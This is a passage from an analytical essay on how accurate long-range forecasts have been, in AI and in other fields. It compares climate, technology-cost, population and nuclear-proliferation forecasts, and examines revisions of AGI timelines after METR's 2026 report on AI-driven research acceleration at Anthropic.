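*AI 2027* allows a rough attempt with real numbers. Its first overall pace multiplier was about 0.65, which happens to match that of Hansen's Scenario B (1/1.54). Hansen's error came mostly from the inputs, whereas computing power grew at mostly the pace *AI 2027* predicted, so the shortfall there seems to come from what the computing power produced. The size of that shortfall depends on the measure. Given the computing power used, AI was far less capable than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, but about as capable as predicted on the corrected time-horizon curve.

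Graders would also have to decide whether to count better algorithms as an input or as part of the forecast being graded. Cotra counted them as an input. But researchers measure algorithmic progress by how much less computation a system needs to reach the same result. If graders treat that progress as an input and measure it from the same results they use to test the forecast, they will explain away most errors about ability. McKitrick and Christy's objection is strong here. It would be safer to count only physical computation as the input and hold forecasters responsible for errors about algorithms.

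The biggest practical obstacle to grading AI forecasts is secrecy. Anyone can measure CO₂ in the air, but Costa's audit showed that few AI systems have public figures for both computation and time horizon. For now, outsiders can grade forecasts of spending much better than forecasts of what a given amount of computation will produce.

Publishing both parts would still make some forecasts easier to test. If AI companies deliberately slow down, nobody will be able to score the AI Futures Project's date of 2027, but graders could check a forecast of what AI should be able to do at each level of computation. An abrupt slowdown could distort that check, because AI could keep improving for a while after companies stopped adding computation. Scenario C failed the second test partly because its forcing stopped growing while its oceans were still warming in response to earlier increases.

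## How accurate have other long-range forecasts been?

Outside climate science, researchers have checked old forecasts of inventions, prices, population and national borders. The accuracy they report ranges from 14% to more than 80%, partly because some things are easier to predict than others and partly because the researchers used very different scoring rules.

### Inventions with a date attached

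In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed a hundred technical innovations that they thought "very likely in the last third of the twentieth century". Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, had eight reviewers rate the list. They judged fewer than half of the forecasts good and timely, a poor result for events described as very likely. But about 80% of the forecasts about computers and communication were correct. Albright thinks this is because computers were already getting steadily cheaper and more capable in 1967, so forecasters had a trend to follow. The economist John Kay lists some of the misses, including artificial moons to light cities and colonies under the sea. He adds that automated grocery stores became technically possible, but people didn't want them.

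Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, looked at nine attributes of forecasts and found that only two made a significant difference to accuracy, the method and how far ahead the forecast looked. They counted a forecast as successful if its timing error was within 30% of the predicted wait, which allowed three years for a ten-year forecast and six for a twenty-year one. Longer forecasts still did much worse, with success rates of 38–39% for forecasts up to ten years ahead and 14% for longer ones, according to Kott and Perconti (2018) in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*. The events came later than predicted about as often as earlier. A related 2012 study for the US Defense Department, described in New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says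 About Predicting Technology* (2026), found that extending measured trends predicted timing better than opinion did.

Kott and Perconti's own results look far better. They took 81 forecasts about what military technology would exist in 2020 from five sources written between 1991 and 2000, one of them a novel. Ten senior US Army scientists judged whether each technology existed, counting it if any technologically developed country had a fully tested prototype, a product for sale or even an experimental deployment. Average accuracy was 76% overall, 87% for forecasts about sensors, communications and computing, and 65% for those about weapons, armour and vehicles.

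The gap between 14% and 76% comes at least partly from different grading rules. Suppose someone predicted in 2020 that AI would reach some level by 2035, and it did so in 2029. Fye's team would call this a failure because the six-year error is more than 30% of the fifteen-year forecast horizon, but Kott and Perconti would call it a success because the technology existed by the deadline. Kott and Perconti also left out vague forecasts and didn't count important technologies that nobody had predicted. Their assessment was not independent, since both worked at the Army Research Laboratory and the judges were Army employees.

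In all three studies, forecasts about computing did better than most others. That success did not extend to the failed predictions of human-level AI that Herbert Simon, I. J. Good and Marvin Minsky made in the 1960s. People could see then that computers were getting cheaper, but they had no comparable trend for how close machines were to human intelligence.

### How quickly does a trend go wrong?

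Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, tested how far forecasters can trust a measured trend. They collected cost records for 66 technologies, from transistors to Japanese beer, and kept the 53 that had clearly become cheaper. For each past year, they took only the previous six years of data, extended the average yearly change and compared the result with what happened. This method, called *hindcasting*, gave them 6,391 forecasts of up to 20 years ahead.

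They assumed that each year's cost equals the previous year's cost, plus the trend, plus a random shock (all measured in logarithms). The next year starts from wherever the cost has ended up, so shocks accumulate. If the forecaster estimates the trend from $m$ yearly changes, the expected squared error after $\tau$ years, as a multiple of the variance of one year's shock, is

$$\tau + \frac{\tau^2}{m}$$

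The first term comes from the accumulated shocks. The second comes from getting the trend slightly wrong, a mistake that repeats every year, so this term eventually becomes the larger of the two. The typical error is the square root of their sum.

| Years ahead | Typical error, trend from 6 years of data | Typical error, trend from 34 years of data |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 shocks | 1.0 shocks |
| 5 | 3.2 | 2.4 |
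| 10 | 5.5 | 3.6 |
| 20 | 10.0 | 5.7 |

The actual squared errors were about twice as large as this simple version predicts. A year of unusually fast progress tends to be followed by another, so shocks partly reinforce each other. Once Farmer and Lafond allowed for this, their formula matched the errors well at almost every forecast horizon up to 20 years.

They applied the corrected formula to solar panels, whose price had fallen by about 10% a year since 1980. The formula implies that a ten-year price forecast will typically be too high or too low by a factor of about two. They also gave a 5% chance that panels would cost at least as much in 2030 as in 2013.

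Farmer and Lafond chose their technologies partly with hindsight. They dropped 13 that hadn't clearly improved over their whole record, including nuclear electricity, which had become more expensive. A forecaster near the start of those records couldn't have known which ones to drop. Farmer and Lafond report that removing various technologies made little difference to their results, but the test is still better evidence about technologies that kept improving than about whether a new one will improve.

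*Wright's law* predicts a technology's cost from its cumulative production instead of time, with each doubling of production lowering the cost by the same percentage. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found this only slightly more accurate than extrapolating a trend over time, and the two methods usually erred in the same direction.

METR's original forecast for AI was a trend of this kind, based on about six years of data. For the five fastest-improving technologies in Farmer and Lafond's data, such as transistors and DNA sequencing, a typical shock equalled half a year to a year of progress. The simple formula then gives a typical error of 1.3 to 2.7 years for a forecast four years ahead. METR's trend had AI reaching a one-month time horizon in spring 2029, four years ahead, but at the recent pace AI would reach it about two years sooner. That would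 be an ordinary error for a short, steep trend, though task lengths may behave differently from costs.

### Experts, models and solar power

Meng, Way and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, tested expert judgement against model-based forecasts for six energy technologies. They ran the models on the data available in various past years, then compared the models' and experts' forecasts with actual costs in 2019. The models' central forecasts were closer, and their ranges captured the actual costs better. For 2030, the experts generally gave narrower ranges than the models, although their record gave them no reason to be more confident.

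Every method underestimated progress in almost all of the six technologies. Laura Diaz Anadon, one of the researchers, warns in CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change* that the study covers one period and related technologies, so its six results aren't independent. By contrast, in the longest forecasts in Farmer and Lafond's larger sample, progress was slightly slower than the trend. They also mention that forecasts of American nuclear power costs were too low by a factor of about three for several decades.

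Experts may forecast better when asked about things they can observe. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a method in which experts rate how complex a technology is and how much each installation needs customizing. A model then converts the ratings into a rate of cost reduction. When researchers tested the method against the history of solar and wind power, 83–100% of the projected cost ranges overlapped with the actual costs.

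The best-known case of repeated underestimation is the solar power forecasts of the International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy. In 2018, its main scenario had yearly solar additions falling to 90 gigawatts by 2035, according to pv magazine's *IEA versus the reality of solar PV* (2018). pv magazine's *IEA lowers 2025-30 forecast for solar growth* (2025) reports that the agency expected additions of nearly 600 gigawatts in 2025. That is more than six times the figure it had forecast for 2035.

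Koomey's *A quick investigation of solar PV projections* describes how the error recurred. Each year the IEA raised its starting point to match the latest installations, but still projected that yearly installations would stay at about that level. The superforecasters made a similar mistake about spending on AI training.

The IEA's figures are scenarios that depend on government policy, so a miss doesn't always mean the agency misjudged the technology. But changes in policy can't easily explain an error that went in the same direction year after year. *The gravity of status quo* (2020) argues that the agency's outlook is biased in favour of fossil fuels. Specialist market analysts' forecasts were also too low, however, so bias against renewables can't be the whole explanation. PV Tech's *IEA may still underestimate solar despite forecast revisions* reports that in 2019 BloombergNEF expected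 124–157 gigawatts of new solar in 2021, and later raised this to 160–209.

The IEA did much better on total energy demand. pv magazine describes an analysis of the IEA's outlooks from 1993 to 2022, which found the demand projections largely accurate and the solar ones far too low. Energy demand changes by only a few percent a year, so assuming little change causes much smaller errors than it does for something that grows several-fold in a decade.

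One of the IEA's 2025 scenarios again shows annual solar additions staying roughly flat, at around 540 gigawatts, according to TaiyangNews' *IEA Forecasts Around 540 GW Annual Solar PV Growth By 2035*. No technology grows exponentially forever, so a forecaster who predicts a plateau every year will eventually be correct. This forecast could be the correct one, since the solar markets in China and the United States are slowing.

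### Population and The Limits to Growth

World population is even easier to project than energy demand. In 1958 the United Nations' middle projection for 2000 was 6.28 billion, 3% above the actual figure of about 6.1 billion. Von Foerster's formula, published in 1960, was 13% too high for 2000. Demographers know how many people are alive and how old they are, and those two facts limit how fast the total can change. They do worse on single countries, where migration matters and errors have less chance to cancel out.

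*The Limits to Growth*, a 1972 book by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, used a computer model to project population, industry, food, resources and pollution together, under several sets of assumptions. In its "standard run", industry and population grow until resources run short, then collapse during the twenty-first century. In 2008 the Australian researcher Graham Turner compared three of the scenarios with 30 years of data and found that the standard run fitted best.

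The collapse in the standard run comes later than the data Turner used, so that result doesn't show that the book was right about collapse, though people often cite it as evidence. In 2021 the analyst Gaya Herrington repeated the exercise with newer data. Two scenarios fitted about equally well, one that ends in collapse and one in which new technology prevents the worst of it. Decades of accurate projections therefore couldn't settle whether collapse would come, which was the question that made the book famous. *AI 2027* has the same problem on a shorter timescale, because its early predictions could prove accurate without showing whether its later ones will.

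### Nuclear weapons and borders after 25 years

Political events don't follow smooth curves, and many people doubt that anyone can predict them decades ahead. Philip Tetlock tested this in 1988 with 13 forecasters and in 1997 with 34 more or less expert ones. They gave the probability that each of 21 countries or groups would declare itself a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also forecast secessions and changes to national borders. The last forecasts came due in 2022, and Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored them all in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (2023).

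The table shows average Brier scores (lower is better). The "base rate" rows show the score from forecasting the same probability for every case, equal to the frequency with which the event occurred. Nobody could have known that frequency in advance.

| Forecast | 5 years | 10 years | 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons: specialists | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Nuclear weapons: others | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
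| Nuclear weapons: base rate | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Nuclear weapons: "no change" | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| Borders: specialists | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Borders: others | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Borders: base rate | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.17 |
| Borders: "no change" | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.23 |

The nuclear specialists predicted which countries would declare nuclear weapons better than other forecasters did. For the 25-year period, they gave an average probability of 72% to the countries that did and 9% to those that didn't, while other forecasters gave 52% and 13%. Specialists had no advantage in forecasting borders, and errors there grew 2.5 times as fast with the length of the forecast as they did for nuclear weapons.

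Nuclear proliferation is probably easier to forecast than border changes because nuclear programmes take years and leave signs, while border changes often depend on wars and collapsing governments, which give less warning. One forecaster said in 1997 that many countries could build a bomb but that strong forces deterred most of them, and named South Asia and North Korea as the main worries. India and Pakistan tested weapons in 1998, and North Korea did so in 2006.

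This is encouraging but thin evidence. Only those three countries changed status, and there were only four specialists in 1988 and eleven in 1997. Tetlock's team had also chosen slow-moving subjects to give forecasters a reasonable chance. The specialists' lead would have been larger if Iran had built a bomb by 2022, and it would have disappeared if there had been a nuclear war, which they had thought less likely than the others did.

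The 1997 forecasts of nuclear war can't be fully scored until 2097, but we can already check whether they are consistent. If a risk stays constant and has probability $p$ over ten years, its probability over a century is

$$1 - (1-p)^{10}$$

The specialists' average was 5% for ten years. If the risk stayed constant, that would imply 40% for a century, which is the average they gave. The others said 13% for ten years, which would imply 75% for a century, but they gave only 42%. They may have expected the danger to fade, but people also tend to underestimate how quickly small risks add up. Anyone who publishes probabilities of AGI for several dates can check their numbers the same way.

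### Which of these do AI dates resemble?

Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, concluded that we can learn little from past forecasting exercises about how accurate forecasts are ten or more years ahead. Most of the forecasts were too vague to judge or came without probabilities. There was usually no baseline for judging how hard they were, and it is unclear how much the forecasters cared about accuracy.

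The studies above only partly avoid these problems. Kott and Perconti had to remove the original forecasters' caveats, so their 76% figure doesn't measure how well calibrated those forecasters were. Tetlock's team had probabilities and baselines but very few events. Farmer and Lafond had thousands of forecasts, but all of them came from a formula, so they don't measure human judgement. A commenter on *How feasible is long-range forecasting?* objected that the question is too general to have one answer, and the differences between fields support that.

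| Field | What people forecast | Years ahead | Typical error | Smooth or one-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climate | Global average temperature | Up to about 50 | Rate of warming off by about 30% | Smooth |
| Population | World total in 2000 | 42 | 3% in the UN's 1958 projection | Smooth |
| Technology costs | Price of solar panels | 10 | A factor of about two (calculated from Farmer and Lafond's formula) | Smooth on average, with shocks |
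| Energy | Yearly solar installations | 7 so far | More than six times too low in the IEA's 2018 scenario | Smooth but fast-growing |
| Technology in general | Year of a given advance | 11 or more | 86% miss by over 30% of the wait | One-off |
| Technology in general | Kahn and Wiener's innovations | Up to 33 | More than half wrong or late; about 20% in computing | One-off |
| Military technology | Whether a system exists by 2020 | 20–30 | About 24% wrong, with early arrivals counted as right | One-off |
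| Geopolitics | New nuclear powers | 25 | Brier score 0.07, against 0.12 for "no change" | One-off |
| Geopolitics | Border changes | 25 | Brier score 0.15, against 0.23 for "no change" | One-off |

Forecasts of computing power, time horizons and AI companies' revenue are best compared with forecasts of technology costs and solar installations. These quantities change fairly smoothly but grow fast, so the very low errors in temperature and population forecasts are a poor guide to how accurately they can be forecast.

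The arrival of AGI is a one-off event, even if a forecaster dates it by extending a smooth trend, because someone has to decide what point on the trend counts as AGI. The nuclear weapons forecasts are only loosely comparable to forecasts of AGI. By 1997 several countries had built bombs, so specialists knew what steps a country had to take first and could look for them. Nobody has built AGI, and researchers disagree about which signs would come before it.

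The general record of dated technology forecasts is the closest comparison for AI forecasts. In July 2026, the Metaculus community's median date for the first general AI system was October 2032, about six years away. Under the 30% rule, that forecast would succeed if the system arrived between late 2030 and the summer of 2034. Among technology forecasts that looked about as far ahead, 38–39% succeeded. AI Impacts' survey of December 2024 put HLMI 18 years away, in 2042. That forecast would succeed if HLMI arrived between about 2037 and 2047, and 14% of technology forecasts that looked that far ahead succeeded. Forecasts about computers and robots did better than average, so these rates may be somewhat too low for AI. The rates give no reason to expect AI forecasts to miss mostly early or mostly late.

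## What do forecasters' changes of date show?

Forecasters keep revising their dates for AGI, and some patterns of revision suggest poor forecasting, whenever AGI arrives. In November 2026, one of the best-known forecasters moved his date earlier by about three years, mostly because of a single report.

### A test that needs no outcome

Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 40% chance of arriving by the end of 2030 and fully expects to say 60% a year from now. They should say 60% already, since they have no reason to wait for a change they can foresee. Today's probability should equal the average of the probabilities they might give later, weighted by how likely they think each one is:

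$$p_{\text{now}} = \mathbb{E}\left[p_{\text{later}}\right]$$

A forecaster can make big changes without having made a mistake. Someone who now says 40% might think next year's evidence is equally likely to move them to 70% or to 10%, which average 40%. But if their probability for a fixed year keeps moving in a direction that other people could have predicted, they are probably reacting too slowly to some of the evidence.

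A median date doesn't follow this rule, because the median wait stays the same if the yearly chance of AGI is constant. If that chance is 20%, the median wait is always 3.1 years, so each year without AGI moves the median date a year later.

| Date, if AGI hasn't arrived | Median date | Chance of arrival by the end of 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | February 2029 | 67% |
| January 2027 | February 2030 | 59% |
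| January 2028 | February 2031 | 49% |

The last column also falls, but the expected change in January 2026 was zero, so this is not the predictable drift that a sound forecaster should avoid. There was a 20% chance that AGI would arrive that year and raise the probability to 100%. Otherwise it would fall to 59%. The weighted average is 0.2 × 100% + 0.8 × 59%, or 67%, which is the probability the forecaster gave.

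Until AGI arrives, we can observe only years without it, so even a perfect forecaster's dates will seem to slip. A critic has to show that they slipped by more than the passage of time would explain. The expected wait can also reasonably grow, because a forecaster who isn't sure whether the yearly chance of AGI is 5% or 35% should take a year without it as some evidence for 5%.

### Metaculus' later date

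Between August 2025 and July 2026, the Metaculus community's median forecast for "weakly general AI" moved from April 2027 to August 2028. The predicted wait grew from about 20 months to about 25.

We can use the August 2025 forecast to work out how much of this came from the passing of time alone. If we spread its probabilities evenly between the dates the community gave, 36% falls before late July 2026. Removing that 36% and rescaling the rest would have moved the median to July 2029, eleven months later than the date the community gave.

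The probability for a fixed date shows the same pattern. The August 2025 forecast implied a 61% chance of arrival by late August 2028. Time alone would have cut that to 39%, but the community said 50%, so something, possibly news about AI or a change in who was forecasting, offset about half of the expected fall. The calculation spreads the probabilities evenly, which is crude, and a smoother curve would probably shrink the gap between 39% and 50%. Still, time alone can account for the whole delay.

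A median forecast can't move earlier just because time passes without HLMI arriving, though. The median HLMI date in AI Impacts' surveys of AI researchers moved from 2061 to 2042, so either researchers must have changed their minds or different people must have answered.

### The AI 2027 authors change direction

Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland's dates have moved both ways.

| When | Kind of figure | Event | Date |
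|---|---|---|---|
| August 2021 | Kokotajlo's median | AGI | About 2029 |
| When work on *AI 2027* began | Kokotajlo's median | AGI | Close to 2027 |
| April 2025 | Scenario in *AI 2027* | Superintelligence | By early 2028 |
| December 2025 | AI Futures Project's model | Automated coder | May 2031 |
| December 2025 | AI Futures Project's model | Superintelligence | July 2034 |
| Before METR's report of November 2026 | Lifland's median | Superhuman AI researcher | About 2030 |
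| After METR's report | Lifland's median | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 |

The December 2025 figures come from 一色 (2026), in *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？*, a Japanese trade-press column that describes the change as a delay of about four years. It attributes the delay to limits included in the new model, such as shortages of power and chips. But the scenario's date was never the authors' median, so their own views moved by less than four years. In January 2026, AI Futures Project published a post to correct what it called common misunderstandings about how its forecasts had changed.

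*AI 2027*'s authors moved their dates earlier again in April 2026. Astral Codex Ten had introduced the forecast a year before with the subtitle "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated", which has proved more accurate than most summaries of the group's views.

These revisions don't drift steadily in one direction, so they pass the first part of the test. The dates got later in 2025, but someone who assumed in early 2026 that this would continue would have been wrong twice that year. The size of the changes is more worrying, especially the change in November.

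### What METR measured at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, caused that change. METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They did the work of about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), and held about fifteen interviews. They also saw internal data on benchmarks, training computation, staff numbers and the use of AI.

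METR's main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. METR compared how fast Anthropic's models gained points before and after October 2025. The later rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, METR judged that the pace of progress on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled, though it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

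Outsiders couldn't have calculated this from public models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes three unreleased models that finished training between July and October. Anthropic had already estimated a speedup of 1.7 when it released its Haiku 5.5 model. Infobae reports that METR's figure was higher because it included newer, unreleased models.

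METR was confident that Anthropic hadn't simply increased its training computation faster than before. It estimated that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration, though this was little more than an informed guess. If that is right, progress without AI's help would run at 1.2 times the old rate, and AI multiplies that by about 1.7 (2 ÷ 1.2). This matches the 1.7-fold speedup that AI Futures took from the report. The same calculation gives 1.2 and 2.1 at the ends of METR's range.

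The staff's own estimates were much higher. In informal polls, users of Anthropic's best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, double the figure reported a few months earlier for an older model. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, because people put little effort into their answers and because one person's faster work doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

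### The missing evidence

METR's full report is about 100 pages long, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Anthropic redacted most of METR's key evidence under a right to remove anything that wasn't public, but METR could still disclose that evidence had been redacted and whether its findings depended on it. METR concedes that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than would be ideal, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to fit the evidence together. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports disagreement within METR's team.

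Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he defended them by saying that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies go faster. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions but thought it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the research. His defence is reasonable, but the redactions still prevent outsiders from judging whether the missing evidence is strong.

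Readers have some reason to want more than a company's summary. The public version of Anthropic's August risk report stated that AI had not yet doubled the speed of the company's research. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version gave a central estimate just below two, and added that this was more likely too high than too low but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and thought "roughly two" would have told readers more. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought the models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

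METR takes no payment from AI companies, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public that month, and investors might welcome evidence of fast progress. But the report could equally frighten them, and METR's team had not expected to find a substantial acceleration, according to thezvi.

### Is the doubling real?

The estimate depends heavily on the analyst's choices. Bot Mutiny reports a range of 1.1 to 2.9 across METR's alternatives. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. METR suggested that this number may be lower either because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks. If the earlier scores were too low, part of the measured acceleration is not real.

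The estimated acceleration also depends on the date chosen for the change in trend. *Over eight months of progress in two*, written after the release of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, quotes two of Anthropic's estimates. With the break placed at Claude Opus 4.5, growth rose from 15.5 points a year to 28.8, or 1.86-fold. With the break placed one model later, it rose from 15.7 to 67.4, or more than fourfold. The second estimate was weaker because it rested on only about two months of progress. METR's result, which includes seven more months of models, is close to the first.

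It's also unclear what Anthropic's index measures. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, guesses that it contains more coding and agent tasks than Epoch AI's original, which depends more on mathematics at the top end. He thinks coding agents matter more for speeding up AI research, so he would watch Anthropic's index most closely. A greater focus on coding and agent tasks would also make it a worse guide to AI's general ability. Naam, whose figures from real work at OpenAI and Google show much shorter horizons than the benchmarks do, would presumably object to both indexes.

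Progress can also speed up for reasons other than AI doing research. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models. But those models began to appear in 2024, so most of their effect should already be included in METR's baseline rate. Reasoning models are therefore a better explanation for the fast progress before October 2025 than for the acceleration afterwards. METR thinks that causes other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025.

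METR also lists reasons why its estimate could be too low. Some growth rates had risen again recently, and the index had sometimes grown more slowly than AI's real-world effects. The evidence as a whole makes some acceleration at Anthropic likely, but it doesn't establish that the figure is two.

### Did the forecasters overreact?

How far a forecaster should move depends on how much more likely the evidence is if fast progress is coming than if it isn't. Suppose Lifland had put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher by the end of 2027 at 20%, an invented figure that fits a median of about 2030. Moving to 50% would be right if METR's report was four times as likely if such an AI arrives by then as if it doesn't. If the report was only twice as likely, he should have moved to 33%. A surprising result from outsiders with unusual access could well justify the factor of four, but a noisy index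 from one company, with most of the supporting evidence missing, makes the factor of two easier to defend.

Doubling the pace of progress isn't enough to produce the new date either. November 2026 to mid-2030 is about 3.6 years. At twice the speed, the same progress would take 1.8 years and finish in autumn 2028. At three times the speed, the top of METR's range, it would finish around January 2028. Lifland's previous forecast presumably allowed for some acceleration already, which would make these dates even later. To get to 2027, he must expect progress to keep speeding up, or think that less remained to be done than he had believed.

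METR gives some support for further acceleration, because it saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks in algorithms, computation or data over the following twelve months. But its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the work, and it isn't confident in its conclusion. The November dates depend on this judgement at least as much as on the 1.9 figure.

Zvi Mowshowitz, writing on thezvi, thinks some people overreacted, and worries that they now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome when it is only a possibility. He also thinks many of the revisions were overdue, since the companies had been describing the acceleration for months. The published numbers partly support this second point. One of Anthropic's estimates was already 1.86 in April, and the estimate released with Claude Opus 5.5, six weeks before METR's report, was at least 1.5.

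If he is right, the forecasters failed the drift test because they moved their dates too late. But the April data were also consistent with an estimate of more than four, and all of these numbers came from a company measuring itself. Waiting for an outside check was sensible if the forecasters had already given some weight to the chance that it would confirm the company's numbers.

They could have shown this by saying in advance what would change their minds. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* did so in April 2026. Its author thought a true fourfold gain very unlikely, but said that believing in one would radically shorten his timelines. He defined a fourfold gain as one that would make Anthropic indifferent between having its AI tools and having employees who worked four times as fast at everything, including meetings. METR's report measured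 the pace of progress rather than staff productivity, so it doesn't settle whether Anthropic has reached that gain.

With more data, we could test for overreaction directly. If a forecaster's changes are unpredictable, as they should be, then the squares of all the changes in their probability for one event, up to and including the final step to 100% or 0%, should add up on average to

$$p_0(1-p_0)$$

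where $p_0$ is the first probability. For someone who starts at 50%, that is 0.25. Forecasters who overreact keep having to reverse themselves, so their totals come out higher.

If a forecaster's median moves from 2027 to about 2030 and back, roughly as the AI Futures dates did, the probability they give to arrival by the end of 2027 might go from 50% to 20% and then to 55%. The squares of those two changes total 0.09 + 0.12, or 0.21. If the probability then went straight to 100% or 0% when the answer became known, the total would be 0.42 or 0.52, about twice the average for a sound forecaster. A sound forecaster can get a total like that on one question by bad luck. Getting it on most questions would be strong evidence of overreaction, but the test needs dated probabilities for fixed years, and the most prominent AI forecasters are mostly known for their medians.
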